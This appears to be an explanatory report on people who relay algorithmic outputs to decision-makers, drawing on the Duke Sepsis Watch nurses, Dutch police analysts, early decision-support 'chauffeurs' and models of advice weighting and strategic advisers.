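# Human intermediaries between algorithms and workplace decision-makers

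## Who stands between the algorithm and the decision-maker

Many organisations use algorithms, computer procedures that turn data into a prediction or a recommendation, to guide decisions that a person still makes. Often a colleague reads the algorithm's output and reports what it means, and the decision-maker relies on that report without ever looking at the output.

When the emergency department of Duke University Hospital, in North Carolina, introduced a program called Sepsis Watch, a nurse relayed its warnings to physicians. The program estimated each patient's chance of developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, within the next four hours. It updated the estimate hourly from the patient's electronic record and showed each patient as a coloured card on a tablet: black for those who already met the criteria for sepsis, red for high risk, orange for medium and yellow for low.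 *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes how a nurse, rather than the physicians, watched the tablet. When a card turned black or red, the nurse telephoned the physician in charge of the patient and passed on the risk category, and the physician decided whether to treat.

In that chain, the algorithm produces an output, the intermediary (here the nurse) receives and reports it, and the decision-maker (here the physician) has the authority to act. The physician hears a few sentences on the telephone and never sees the card, so what the physician learns about the score depends on what the nurse chooses to mention.

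Intermediaries between algorithms and decision-makers work in quite different trades. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* follows a case in the Dutch police over 31 months, in which intelligence officers translated an algorithm's predictions of where and when crimes would occur for police managers. "Translation" in this literature means restating knowledge from one setting so that it has meaning in another. Weather forecasters read the output of computer models and brief the officials who decide whether to close a road or evacuate a town. Bank advisers present an algorithm's investment recommendation to a client, who decides what to do with the money. Organisation researchers call these intermediaries algorithmic brokers when their job is to connect an algorithm's builders with its users.

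The intermediary differs from the better-known "human in the loop", who sees the output and also makes the decision. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024) gives a typical case of the latter. An algorithm predicts how employable a job seeker is and recommends, say, funding a training course, and an employment official reviews the recommendation and makes the final decision. The official knows the labour market but, like the Duke physician, is not an expert in algorithms. Unlike the physician, the official has nobody to ask what the recommendation means. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of what workers need from AI at work, found some workers who had to explain to customers a decision the system had already made. Like the nurse, these workers pass on a system's output, but the customers receiving it have no decision to make.

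The intermediary is also different from the developer who explains how a model works. A developer can say what data went into the sepsis model and how often it errs across thousands of patients, but the physician wants to know about the man in bed 15.

### Why organisations put someone there

The plainest reason for using an intermediary is that frontline staff have limited attention. Duke's emergency department saw about 80,000 visits a year, and the hospital's frontline staff had already grown tired of earlier automatic alerts. According to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, the clinical team concluded that these staff might be the wrong people to receive more warnings, and gave the job of sorting the warnings to the rapid response nurses, who attend patients whose condition is worsening.

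A second reason is opacity, the difficulty of seeing why an algorithm produced a given output. Sometimes a model combines so many measurements that people may be unable to follow its mathematics. In other cases people could understand the details, but those who hold them do not share them. Either way, the decision-maker sees only a number or colour, and an organisation may hope that someone with more time or training can interpret it.

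This reason is weaker than it looks. Sendak and colleagues point out that physicians act every day on laboratory results without knowing in detail how the laboratory produced them. It is enough that physicians know how often a test misses a disease or raises a false alarm, and that regulators check the laboratories. By this argument, a physician could use an opaque risk score directly if somebody had measured its errors. An intermediary may also be unable to do much about opacity. For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the Duke nurses and seven of the physicians, and both groups said they lacked the knowledge to judge whether the model was valid. The nurses had extensive training in the application and the workflow, but they could not tell how the model worked any better than the physicians could.

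Hospitals also put nurses between the algorithm and the physician when the algorithm is easy to understand. *Emergency department nurse-led systematic nursing model for septic shock* describes an alarm that adds up standard clinical scores by fixed rules, which any physician could check by hand. A nurse received the alarm, had five minutes for a preliminary assessment, and then notified the team. The nurse's role was to take a first look at the patient while the physician was busy elsewhere.

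There is also a gap between developers and the work their systems are meant to support. For *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman spent two years with developers who were building a system to help a large international organisation hire staff. The developers tried to keep the hiring experts out of the process so that the system's findings would be independent of the experts' opinions, but they struggled because the system also had to be relevant to hiring. People who build a model this way are badly placed to tell a manager what its output means for a particular candidate. Someone who knows the manager's work has a better chance, but may know little about the model.

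### Carrying a message and making sense of it

In the simplest account, an intermediary is a conduit, someone who passes the algorithm's output on without changing its content. One of the Duke physicians had roughly this role in mind when comparing the nurses to an air traffic controller, who gathers information and passes it to whoever needs it. The physician expected the nurses to do this only until the hospital found a way for the computer to do it.

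Nurses partly determined what the physician was told and when. One nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that in a usual call, the nurse gave the patient's name and bed, said he had come up as high risk, mentioned the cough that had brought him in and the tests and antibiotics already under way, and asked whether the physician was thinking of sepsis. The added details were meant to show that the caller had read the chart. Nurses also said that when a record held little information, they often waited for more before they felt confident enough to call.

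The French sociologist Bruno Latour described this difference as one between "intermediaries" and "mediators". An intermediary transmits something without transforming it, so anyone who knows the input can predict the output. A mediator transforms, translates or distorts what it carries, so the input is a poor guide to the output. By this test, someone who saw only the card in the Duke case could predict the risk category the physician would hear, but probably not much else. Latour's vocabulary is awkward for general use because it reserves the ordinary word, "intermediary", for the passive case. The philosopher Lazar (2024), who writes about digital platforms, rejects it for that reason in *Governing the Algorithmic City* and uses "intermediary" for any go-between, passive or active. The word has that neutral sense in the rest of this report.

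Researchers in organisation studies call the more active intermediary's work sensemaking, or working out what an ambiguous signal means in a particular situation so that people can act on it. The idea comes largely from the psychologist Karl Weick. In *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing*, Weick (2020) describes it as a sequence. People begin in a flux of events that could mean several things. They simplify it into a hunch, put the hunch into words that others can share, and act on those words, which changes the events they began with.

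The sepsis call follows this sequence closely. A red card, a cough and a half-finished set of tests could have several explanations. The nurse forms a hunch about which one is right and suggests it to the physician, who decides whether to order treatment. Any order goes into the record that the model uses to calculate its next estimate. One physician noticed that whenever they ordered blood cultures, which test for infection in the blood, a call from Sepsis Watch seemed to follow an hour later. If the orders were triggering the calls, the model was responding to the physician's own suspicion of infection, which the nurse then relayed back to the physician.

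Under Weick's definition, the result of sensemaking must be plausible but need not be true. One of Weick's examples is the two American fighter pilots who shot down two friendly helicopters over Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. They acted on a reading of the situation that made sense to them at the time. An intermediary who makes sense of an algorithm's output may therefore improve it or make it worse.

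### Measuring how far advice moves people

Psychologists have a standard procedure for studying advice, the judge-advisor method, in which the "judge" is the decision-maker. A participant makes a first judgement, receives advice, and then makes a final judgement. For numerical questions the usual measure is the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final judgement − first judgement) ÷ (advice − first judgement)

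Weight on advice measures how far people move from their first guess toward the advice they receive. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used it in *Algorithm appreciation*, in an experiment where participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds, and guessed again. A participant who went from 143 pounds to 149 would have moved 6 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, a weight on advice of 30%. Staying at 143 would give 0% and adopting 163 would give 100%. Logg and colleagues report that people typically move 30 to 35% of the way. That is usually too little, since someone advised by one randomly chosen person would generally do best to average the two guesses.

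The measure is undefined when the first guess equals the advice, and it is unstable when the two are close. A participant who moves from 162 to 165 after advice of 163 has a weight of 300%, which researchers commonly cap at 100%. The measure also doesn't work for yes-or-no questions. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked participants to predict outcomes such as whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and recorded each answer and the participant's confidence in it before and after AI advice. From such data, researchers count how often people agree with the advice or switch to it.

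Moving towards advice is good only if the advice is good. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, therefore distinguishes reliance, which is acting on advice, from appropriate reliance, which is acting on advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Both differ from trust, an attitude that people may report without acting on it.

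The main limitation of the standard procedure for this subject is that participants get the advice directly, without an intermediary. With an intermediary, there are two weights to measure: how far the intermediary moves towards the algorithm's estimate, and how far the decision-maker moves towards the intermediary's. Suppose that both start at 143 pounds and the algorithm's estimate is 163. The intermediary moves halfway and reports 153. The decision-maker moves 30% of the way to that figure and ends at 146. Measured against the algorithm's estimate, the decision-maker's weight on advice is only 15%. It would have been 30% if the intermediary had passed on 163 unchanged and the decision-maker had given it the same weight.

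That is a loss unless the intermediary had a good reason to doubt the 163. An experimenter who recorded only the final 146 could not tell whether the intermediary had been cautious or the decision-maker stubborn. Few studies compare the same advice with and without an intermediary, so much of the evidence on the role is indirect.

### Three views of the role

Suppose that a red card comes up at Duke for a patient with chronic lung disease. The nurse reads the notes and thinks that the lungs account for the fast breathing and that there is no infection. (Physicians there did complain of false alarms in patients like this.)

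On the conduit view, the nurse should report a high risk of sepsis and leave the rest to the physician, or the hospital should send the card directly to the physician's screen. On the sensemaker view, the nurse should report the score with its likely explanation, because a risk category alone is not much help to a busy physician. On the third view, the nurse is a hidden decision-maker. The nurse either waits, or calls to say that it is probably the lungs and the physician agrees. Either way, the nurse has in practice decided the case before any call. This third view describes what tends to happen, while the other two are mainly about what should happen, so a person could consistently want a sensemaker and expect a hidden decision-maker.

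The conduit view is much stronger if the nurse's reading of the case adds nothing to the algorithm's score. That depends largely on whether the nurse has private information, meaning knowledge of the case that the algorithm lacks. The nurses at Duke probably had some. One relied most on the notes that emergency staff were writing, and Sandhu and colleagues do not mention notes in their examples of the model's inputs, which include laboratory values, vital signs and medications. The views also differ on whether physicians follow a colleague's voice more readily than a card, whether patients get treatment any sooner as a result, how much of the uncertainty in the original estimate reaches the physician, and who is responsible if the patient with bad lungs turns out to have sepsis after all. One nurse at Duke recalled that physicians worried at first about a malpractice suit if they took the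 call, decided not to treat, and were wrong.

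## The case for passing the output on unchanged or removing the intermediary

If the nurse at Duke knew nothing about a patient except the colour of the card, nothing the nurse said on the telephone could give the physician more information about whether the patient had sepsis than the card did. The case for passing the output on unchanged starts from this point, which can be stated mathematically.

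### What a restatement can add

The relevant result is the data-processing inequality, from information theory, the mathematics of signals and messages. Write Y for the outcome (sepsis or no sepsis), A for the algorithm's output and M for the message that reaches the decision-maker. The mutual information I(Y; A) measures how far, on average, knowing A reduces uncertainty about Y. Its unit is the bit, the amount of information that settles a fair coin toss. If the intermediary composes M from A alone, perhaps with some random slips, then

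I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; A)

A physician who already has the card learns nothing new about the patient from the nurse's message, because the message depends only on the card and chance. The card and message together therefore provide exactly I(Y; A) of information, and the message alone can't provide more than the two together.

The nurse's message carries as much information as the card when the physician can infer the card from the message, as when the nurse says "high risk" for red. The message usually carries less if the nurse calls both red and orange "raised risk" or occasionally misreads the screen.

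Suppose that a yes-or-no alert is right 80% of the time, and that the person relaying it reverses one message in ten at random. The message is right when a correct alert gets through intact or when a wrong one happens to get reversed:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.72 + 0.02 = 74%

The six-point drop in accuracy understates how much information is lost. If "yes" and "no" cases are equally common and the alert errs equally often on both, the alert carries about 0.28 bits of information about the outcome and the intermediary's message carries about 0.17, a loss of more than a third.

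The inequality does assume a listener who can extract everything the output contains. A physician who doesn't know what orange means learns little from an orange card, so a nurse who explains the colours is useful even if the nurse knows nothing about the patient. A defender of the conduit view would probably answer that a printed key next to the tablet could explain them just as well.

### When the intermediary knows something about the case

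The argument fails when the intermediary has private information, U, that the algorithm lacks. The message can then depend on U as well, and the most information it can carry about Y rises from I(Y; A) to I(Y; A, U). *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) models this kind of private information, but there it belongs to a decision-maker who gets the recommendation directly. The paper's benchmark is full automation, in which the algorithm makes the best choice it can from its own data. A person who also knows U could beat that benchmark, because two cases that look identical in the data may call for different actions.

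The result of an assisted decision is the outcome of following the recommendations exactly, plus the gain or loss from the person's departures from them. The same sum applies to an intermediary who alters the recommendations before passing them on. Those changes may improve the result if the intermediary has information the algorithm lacks.

An intermediary's private information has to be good enough to make more than half of their reversals correct, or they won't improve on an untouched alert. In the earlier example, the alert is right 80 times in 100. If the intermediary reverses ten of those 100 alerts, each reversal of a wrong alert raises accuracy by one percentage point and each reversal of a correct one lowers it by one. Ten random reversals will hit about two wrong alerts and eight correct ones, which gives the 74% above. If five of the ten alerts were wrong, accuracy stays at 80%,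 and if eight were wrong, it rises to 86%.

That assumes both kinds of error are equally bad. McLaughlin and Spiess drop this assumption in an example about hiring, where rejecting a good worker and hiring a bad one do different amounts of harm. Their rule also applies to sepsis alerts. If missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the intermediary should cancel an alert only when more than 90% sure that it is false.

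Private information can improve decisions. In an online experiment, McLaughlin and Spiess asked people to make 25 hypothetical hiring decisions and randomly varied which algorithm advised them. People did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that they would follow it only where they were unsure. With that advice, they outperformed both people without advice and the best algorithm alone. The experiment had no intermediary, and such results aren't typical. In a review that McLaughlin and Spiess cite, the assisted person did best in only 16 of 53 articles.

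Even an intermediary with private information has a reason to pass the output on unchanged. The nurse who suspects the lungs can report both the card and the chart finding ("red card, and he has chronic lung disease") or only a conclusion drawn from them ("it's probably his lungs"). By the same inequality, the conclusion cannot contain more information about the outcome than the card and the chart finding together. Reporting both is a softer version of the conduit view, since the nurse adds something but the physician still hears what the algorithm produced. The drawback is that the physician has to spend time combining the two.

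### Consistency and tracing errors

An organisation that passes outputs on unchanged can also check them against what happened later. In the relay example, 26 of every 100 messages are wrong, of which 18 are model errors that the intermediary passed on and 8 are correct alerts that the intermediary reversed. Two more model errors are missing from the 26 because the intermediary happened to reverse them too.

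An auditor who had only the messages would put the model's error rate at 26% when it is 20%, and might ask the developers to fix the model when much of the problem arose in the phone calls. With a log of both alerts and messages, the auditor could separate the model's errors from those introduced by phone. But a phone call leaves no record unless someone writes down what the nurse said.

Passing alerts on unchanged also makes treatment more consistent. If one nurse calls at once and another waits for fuller notes, two patients with the same score may get different treatment depending on who is on shift. The model's mistakes will be consistent too. If it scores patients with chronic lung disease too high, it will do so for every such patient, and a conduit will relay every false alarm. But developers are more likely to find an error that follows a pattern than one that varies with the staff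 rota.

The arguments for an intermediary who passes the output on unchanged also support removing the intermediary, which their defenders may not want. If the ideal intermediary changes nothing, a screen could show the decision-maker the same output without the added salary, delay and chance of error. The Duke physician who compared the nurses to air traffic controllers had already concluded this.

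### The chauffeurs of the 1970s and 1980s

Companies faced a similar choice when they first built "decision support systems", interactive programs that let managers explore data and models for problems with no set procedure, such as choosing investments or planning advertising. The sales pitch was that managers would use the terminal themselves, but often somebody else operated it for them. People in the field called that person an intermediary or a "chauffeur".

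EDP Analyzer (1976), a trade report, describes a company where staff analysts trained in APL, a programming language, used the terminals and reported to the decision-makers. Senior executives very rarely used the terminals themselves, though some could have.

The most systematic account comes from Peter Keen of MIT, who went through 30 published descriptions of such systems for a meeting near Vienna in June 1980. Fick and Sprague, in *Decision Support Systems*, published the papers. Keen concluded that managers frequently used the systems through intermediaries, and that little interactive problem-solving took place. The intermediaries' jobs differed a good deal:

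- With a portfolio management system, secretaries worked the terminal and managers specified the output they wanted.
- With a marketing system, the intermediary only pushed buttons and made no decisions.
- With an IBM mapping program, the chauffeur served as "teacher and translator", so that users could find as many solutions as possible in a short time.

The first two jobs are close to pure conduits. The third already involves a good deal of explanation.

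Watson (2018), in *Revisiting Ralph Sprague's Framework for Developing Decision Support Systems*, recalls that business people of the 1970s were proud of knowing nothing about computers. Some would say, "I don't use computers; I have people who do that for me." Users had to type commands, and intermediaries, or chauffeurs, often ran the systems for executives even though the developers insisted that the systems were easy to use. Watson is writing partly from memory, as a friend and co-author of Ralph Sprague, one of the field's pioneers, but Sprague's own paper at the 1980 meeting supports the recollection. In it, Sprague predicted that most users would need or want a "facilitator" who knew the problem area well and understood what the computer could do.

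A chauffeur would have been a serious handicap if working at the terminal had clearly improved managers' thinking. Steven Alter looked for such an effect in a doctoral thesis on systems in business use. In *Why is Man-Computer Interaction Important for Decision Support Systems?* (1977), he reported that the expected "synergy" of man and machine never became dramatic enough to justify the attention it got. Users almost always found it very hard to say what direct interaction had done for the end result. This doesn't prove that it did nothing. In Keen's cases, users named insight and learning among the main benefits, and a manager who sends a secretary to the terminal presumably misses some of both.

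Some executives wanted to remove the intermediary. Rockart and Treacy (1980), in *Executive Information Support Systems*, studied 20 companies that were giving top managers computer-based information. The president of a machinery manufacturer complained of relying too much on staff to rework and graph data that came straight from the computer. Ben Heineman, who ran the conglomerate Northwest Industries, went much further and wanted to avoid "being the captive of any particular source of information".

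In January 1977 the six top executives at Northwest got a system with more than 70 ready-made reports and some simple analysis. By February Heineman had reached its limits. The company brought in a more powerful language, and Heineman learned to program in it and kept terminals at home and on holiday. Heineman thought a chief executive brings knowledge to an analysis that staff lack, so it was often better to do the analysis personally than to assign it. In the terms used above, the decision-maker held the private information, and an intermediary separated it from the data.

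The specialists at Northwest stayed on as "coaches". They rarely wrote reports any more, and instead trained managers, helped them find out whether the data they needed existed, and advised on which kind of analysis suited a question. Other companies kept something closer to the old arrangement. At the forest products firm Weyerhaeuser, the controller's staff could call up about 200 standard reports, but none of the staff wanted to program, so a programmer attached to the department produced any new report within 24 hours. Rockart and Treacy thought that many senior executives would never get closer to the computer than putting requests to a well-equipped staff.

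*Decision Support Systems or Whatever Happened to M.I.S.?* (1982; M.I.S. means management information systems) was more bluntly sceptical, predicting that very few chief executives would choose to become computer programmers, with or without the new systems. That was probably true, but easier software soon made it less relevant. In *State of the Art of Research in Management Support Systems*, Scott Morton (1983) describes a survey of 237 firms, 53% of which had financial modelling systems. Of those, 56% used commercial modelling languages, which allowed "the decision maker or related staff" to build a model without a data-processing specialist.

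The words "or related staff" matter because cheap computers and easier languages removed the need for someone to operate the machine, but not for an analyst to use it on a manager's behalf. EDP Analyzer (1982) describes a company that had just set up a small group to improve the information and analysis available to decision-makers. The group's manager had a background in operations research and consulting, and one of its two staff members had a doctorate in mathematics, which suggests they were hired to do more than operate a computer. By the middle of the decade, Watson writes, attention had moved to "executive information systems", and from the early 1990s to "business intelligence", the name under which companies now buy dashboards.

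This history is better evidence of what happened to the chauffeur's job than of whether people made better decisions without a chauffeur. It consists of case studies, a survey and recollections, none of which compared the same decision with and without one. Rockart and Treacy also chose companies that had made a serious effort, most of them with systems that people there considered successful.

### A manager with a personal AI

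A manager in 2026 can question a language model in plain English, so having to learn commands is largely no longer an obstacle. The manager may ask the model instead of an analyst, or for a second opinion after the analyst has reported. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, analyse how the second case affects the adviser. Their adviser may be a professional or a company's own software, and the results apply equally to an intermediary who chooses which figure to report.

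The decision-maker in the model wants to estimate an unknown number and starts with a guess, m. The adviser recommends a figure, s. With probability p the decision-maker also consults a personal AI, which gives a figure, c. The final estimate is a weighted average, where a and b stand for trust in the adviser and in the AI, each relative to the decision-maker's trust in the first guess:

without the AI: (m + a·s) ÷ (1 + a)

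with the AI: (m + a·s + b·c) ÷ (1 + a + b)

The adviser wants the final estimate to land on a target, r, which may be the truth or may be something that suits the adviser's employer. The adviser can predict c, for instance by putting the question to the same AI, but has to choose s without knowing whether the decision-maker will consult it. The best choice is

s = r + (r − m)/a + Δ(r − c)

The second term corrects for the decision-maker's first guess. The third pushes the recommendation away from the AI's figure, to cancel some of its influence. Its strength is

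Δ = (1 + 1/a) × pt ÷ [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p], where t = b ÷ (1 + a)

Here t is the AI's influence compared with that of the adviser and the first guess together.

For example, a manager guesses that next month's sales will be 100 units, the analyst knows that 100 is right, and the AI would predict 120. The manager trusts all three figures equally and has a 50% chance of consulting the AI. If the analyst reports 100, the manager's final estimate is 100 without the AI and about 107 with it. By the formula, the analyst should report about 94. The manager's final estimate is then 97 without the AI and about 105 with it, and the average squared error falls from 22 to 15.

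So an analyst who only wants the manager to reach the right answer has a reason to report the wrong number. Giving the manager direct access to a second source gives the analyst a motive to alter what they pass on, even though that access seems to offer a way around the analyst's influence. A manager who never opened the AI is then three units off, because the analyst corrected for advice the manager never saw.

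The adviser's remaining error disappears if the manager always or never consults the AI, because the adviser then knows what to correct for. In this example, the error is greatest when the manager consults the AI 60% of the time. It also grows with trust in the AI. Liu and Sinchaisri show that trust rises if the decision-maker believes the AI has personal context that the adviser lacks. In their model, this happens even if the AI has no such context.

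In the model, the decision-maker takes the adviser's figure at face value, but a real manager who learned that the adviser was skewing the numbers would probably start to discount them.

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an experiment in which 69 people on a university course played a city manager making forecasts. The researchers fixed all the advice beforehand and labelled it as coming from the city's "enterprise AI", a personal AI or a human expert. When participants saw both AI figures, their final forecasts fitted a weighted average of their own first forecast (35%), the enterprise AI's figure (37%) and the personal AI's figure (28%).

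Participants did not always get the personal AI's advice when it was available. In ten rounds, they had to type a code within a time limit to see it. They obtained the advice in about half the rounds with a four-character code and about a quarter with a ten-character code. Of the 69 participants, 20 never obtained it and three obtained it in all ten rounds. Some of the failures were due to slow typing, since 31 of 58 attempts at the hardest setting were unsuccessful.

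The experimenters also tested a crude version of the adviser's counter-move, placing the enterprise figure as far from the true answer as the personal AI's figure, but on the opposite side. Anyone who averaged the two figures would have been exactly right. Participants had an average error of 24.9, compared with 30.3 with unadjusted advice, but the estimate of the difference was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Participants still gave some weight to their own first forecasts, which the crude version did not account for.

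In a course assignment with preset numbers, people with direct access to two machine forecasts still had to decide how much each was worth. The assignment can't show how often managers consult AI at work, or whether companies employ fewer analysts when managers do.

### Who does the interpreting

The main reply to the case for removing the intermediary is that a manager who drops the analyst still has to work out what a forecast means for a particular product or patient, and whether the algorithm has missed something. The manager may be better or worse placed than the analyst to do this. Managers in the Dutch police, for example, got little use out of plain lists of predictions.

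A language model can take over part of the analyst's work, but the data-processing inequality still applies. If a manager pastes in a sales forecast and asks what it means, the answer may be much clearer than the forecast, but any new information about next month's sales has to come from the model's general knowledge, other data it can reach, or what the manager types in. If only the analyst has heard that a large customer is about to leave, that fact will be missing from both the forecast and the model's answer.

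Removing the intermediary is therefore most attractive when the decision-maker holds the private information. In an example from the 1980 proceedings, a police sergeant in Santa Clara County, California, used the IBM mapping program to redraw patrol beats, trying out different boundaries on a screen that showed data on calls for service. When experimenters later gave the same problem to a standard optimisation method, its solution was less satisfactory than the sergeant's. The sergeant knew the work and could apply that knowledge directly in the analysis.

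Direct access also takes time. Rockart and Treacy warned that an executive who wanted to do personal analysis had to commit significant time and energy, and believe that the result would be better than what the staff already produced. Heineman met both conditions. An emergency physician might well meet the second condition, but the hospital had put a nurse in front of the tablet because its frontline staff had no attention to spare.

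## The case for the intermediary as a sensemaker

People who see the intermediary as a sensemaker think most of the work begins after the algorithm produces its output. Sendak and colleagues, who built and evaluated Sepsis Watch, concluded that clinical decisions need an explanation, even though a model's outputs do not, and that getting from an output to a decision takes a great deal of labour.

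Luo and Lu (2026) make a more ambitious case in *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation*. They propose placing a nurse between a symptom-checking program and the patient, who is the decision-maker here. The program covers the "what" (what might be wrong and how urgent it is), and the nurse covers the "so what" and "now what". A label such as "moderate risk" means little to someone without clinical training, so the nurse explains what it implies for this patient and what could happen if they do nothing. The nurse also calms patients who are frightened by the label, presses those who shrug it off, and overrules the program when its advice doesn't fit the case. Luo and Lu don't test this proposal, but they call for trials that would measure whether patients understand the advice and how much nursing time it takes.

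### Differences of wording, meaning and interest

The theory behind this view comes from research on how specialists share what they know. Carlile's *Transferring, Translating and Transforming* distinguishes three kinds of boundary between groups, each taking more work to cross than the last. It illustrates the theory with a car company that was developing a new engineering tool.

A syntactic boundary is a difference in wording. Once both sides share a vocabulary, they can transfer what they know. A physician who doesn't know that red stands for high risk faces a syntactic boundary, which a printed key is enough to cross.

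At a semantic boundary, both sides know the words but understand different things by them. One Duke nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that physicians were reluctant to treat patients whose vital signs were stable, although the program was meant to catch patients before they became unstable. The physicians took "high risk" as an incorrect description of the patient's present state, while the nurse took it as a forecast. Carlile's remedy is translation, which in this case could be as short as "he looks fine now, but this is about the next four hours".

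A pragmatic boundary exists where groups have different interests. What one group knows or wants creates problems for another, so the two have to negotiate, and one or both may have to change how they work. Duke had a strong interest in early treatment because American hospitals must report how well they comply with a federal sepsis protocol that requires dozens of steps within six hours. But the emergency physicians had to deal with the interruptions, and some feared lawsuits.

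In *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence*, the doctoral thesis that contains the Dutch police study, Waardenburg (2021) concludes from this scheme that a go-between is useful only at the semantic boundary. People can cross a syntactic boundary without one, and a go-between cannot settle a conflict of interest. In practice, it may be hard to tell which boundary someone is at. A better explanation helps a physician who has misunderstood the forecast, but not one who understands it and has six other patients waiting.

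### What a translator has to know

Røvik (2016), in *Knowledge Transfer as Translation*, divides the translation of working practices from one organisation to another into two steps. Someone first takes the practice out of its source setting by putting it into words (de-contextualising), then fits those words to the routines and skills of the new setting (contextualising). With Sepsis Watch, the developers did much of the first step when they turned a continuous risk score into a few coloured categories. The nurse did the second by turning a red card into a question about a particular man with a cough.

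Røvik also says that a translator can copy the material, add to it, omit part of it or alter it. A nurse who says only "high risk" is copying, while mentioning the cough would be adding. Leaving out how often the model is wrong would be omitting, and saying "it's probably his lungs" instead of giving the score would be altering. In Røvik's theory, the best choice depends on how easily the source practice can be put into words, how much the knowledge can change without losing its value, and how similar the two settings are.

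A translator has to know both settings, which Røvik calls "contextual bilingualism". Waardenburg illustrates this with the first sentence of Albert Camus's novel *L'Étranger*, "Aujourd'hui, maman est morte", which most English readers know as "Mother died today". "Maman" is closer to "mom", and moving "today" to the end of the sentence shifts the emphasis from time to the mother. To notice that shift, a translator has to know both French and how much time mattered to Camus.

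In 2020 the organisation researchers Kellogg, Valentine and Christin extended the idea to algorithms, proposing that "algorithmic brokers" would emerge to translate predictions for the people who use them. Waardenburg explains that developers and users usually know too little about each other's work, which creates a need for someone between them. Kellogg had earlier studied a hospital undergoing reform, where low-status brokers took on tasks that neither the medical staff nor the lawyers saw as theirs, and kept the two groups from having to deal with each other. People may therefore value a broker for sparing them contact with the other group rather than for helping them understand it.

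Waardenburg objects to the proposal because a broker can't be bilingual if nobody can follow the model. A person spots spam by recognising the kind of message, such as a phishing scam or a sales pitch for Viagra. A learning algorithm may add up weights for words like "click", "dollar" and "price", whatever order they come in. The broker would then have nothing to translate that a person would recognise as a reason. The Dutch police officers ran into this difficulty and ended up replacing the predictions with their own judgement.

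The Duke team partly addressed this by giving staff a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, designed like a drug label. It listed the model's measured performance and warned against using the model in intensive care without further evaluation. It also stated that the model gives no rationale for a high score and that staff should weigh the output together with other clinical information. Staff who have read the sheet know something about how the model behaves, but not how it computes its scores. That may be enough for most telephone calls, but it won't help when a physician asks why the model flagged a particular patient.

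### The nurses' work at Duke

Sandhu and colleagues held their interviews between January and April 2019, starting four months after the program's launch. The interviews lasted 35 minutes on average and went through the workflow step by step. The eight nurses had four to 30 years of nursing experience.

The nurses saw the coloured cards on a tablet, with signs such as the white blood cell count and lactate, a substance in the blood that often rises in severe sepsis. Separate tabs listed patients waiting for a first look, patients the physician had ruled out and patients under treatment. A red card was weak evidence by itself. According to Sendak and colleagues, a card turned red when the score passed 60%, and only 20% of alerts at that threshold were correct.

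The designers had expected the nurse to read the tablet and make the phone call, but the nurses opened the patient's record first. One described checking why the patient had come in, as well as the medical history, laboratory values, vital signs and medications. Another interviewee called this "due diligence" because it prepared the nurse for the physician's questions.

By the end of the call, the nurse needed the physician to decide whether to start the sepsis protocol, keep watching, or rule sepsis out. One physician had found these options unwieldy at first but thought the nurses had become more comfortable "guiding us to an answer". Nurses grouped patients from the same part of the department into one call, avoided calling just before a shift change, and often began by asking whether it was a good time. If the physician agreed to treat, the nurse tracked the patient on the tablet until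 the treatment steps were complete, and followed up with the physician or the bedside nurse when something was missing. The nurses had no authority to diagnose or treat, and one said they did not argue with a physician who wasn't worried, because the physician knew the patient and the nurse was only looking at a screen.

The calls often caused friction. A physician resuscitating someone could be out of reach for an hour or two. The nurses worked elsewhere in the hospital and had no previous relationship with the emergency physicians, so several found it hard to speak freely. A physician who took the call then had to find the junior doctor and the bedside nurse to pass the message on, which added another intermediary.

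Some physicians asked why the program had flagged a patient who did not look septic, and the nurses didn't know. Dina Sarro, one of the Duke nurses, said in a press article, *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm."

The complaint that most weakens the sensemaking view is that many calls contained nothing new. One physician said that every call was disruptive, and that a call without new information was "even less helpful". Sandhu and colleagues thought the emergency physicians' complaint was reasonable. After the interviews, the program stopped requiring nurses to call about patients for whom the physician had already clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment.

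### Repair

In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins describe much of the nurses' work at Duke as repair. In their account, a new system breaks existing working relationships, which someone has to mend before the system can work. Royer (2020), in a summary with the same title, explains that Sepsis Watch reversed the usual hierarchy because nurses who had never seen the patient were phoning senior physicians about a diagnosis. According to Data & Society, the research institute that published the study, the nurses coped partly by learning the team's schedules, gauging physicians' moods by asking how they were, and drawing on their own clinical expertise. Elish and Watkins call part of this work emotional labour and argue that organisations tend to overlook and undervalue it.

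Repair is not quite the same as sensemaking. Asking a tired physician "how are you?" adds no meaning to a risk score, though it may affect whether the physician considers the score. In Carlile's terms, the nurses were also working on a difference of interest, and Waardenburg expects a go-between to help little with that. They still seem to have helped, since Sandhu and colleagues report that collaboration improved over time. But the department's medical and nursing directors were also explaining the program to physicians in those early weeks, so the nurses' work may not account for all of the improvement.

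### What a call adds to a score

A call like the one about the man with the cough can add current facts, a reason and a proposed action, and the caller can choose when to make it.

Most obviously, the nurse adds facts. The nurse has just read the record, including notes that the model may not use, and knows which tests and drugs the patient has already had. But the score already reflects some of what the nurse reads out, such as laboratory values. If the nurse mentions a high lactate result in support of a red card, the physician may count the same evidence twice.

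The cough also suggests a reason, a chest infection, which the physician can check. But that reason comes from the nurse, and the model may have produced a high score because of something else. A physician who hears "high risk" and then "he came in with a cough" could easily mistake the cough for the model's explanation.

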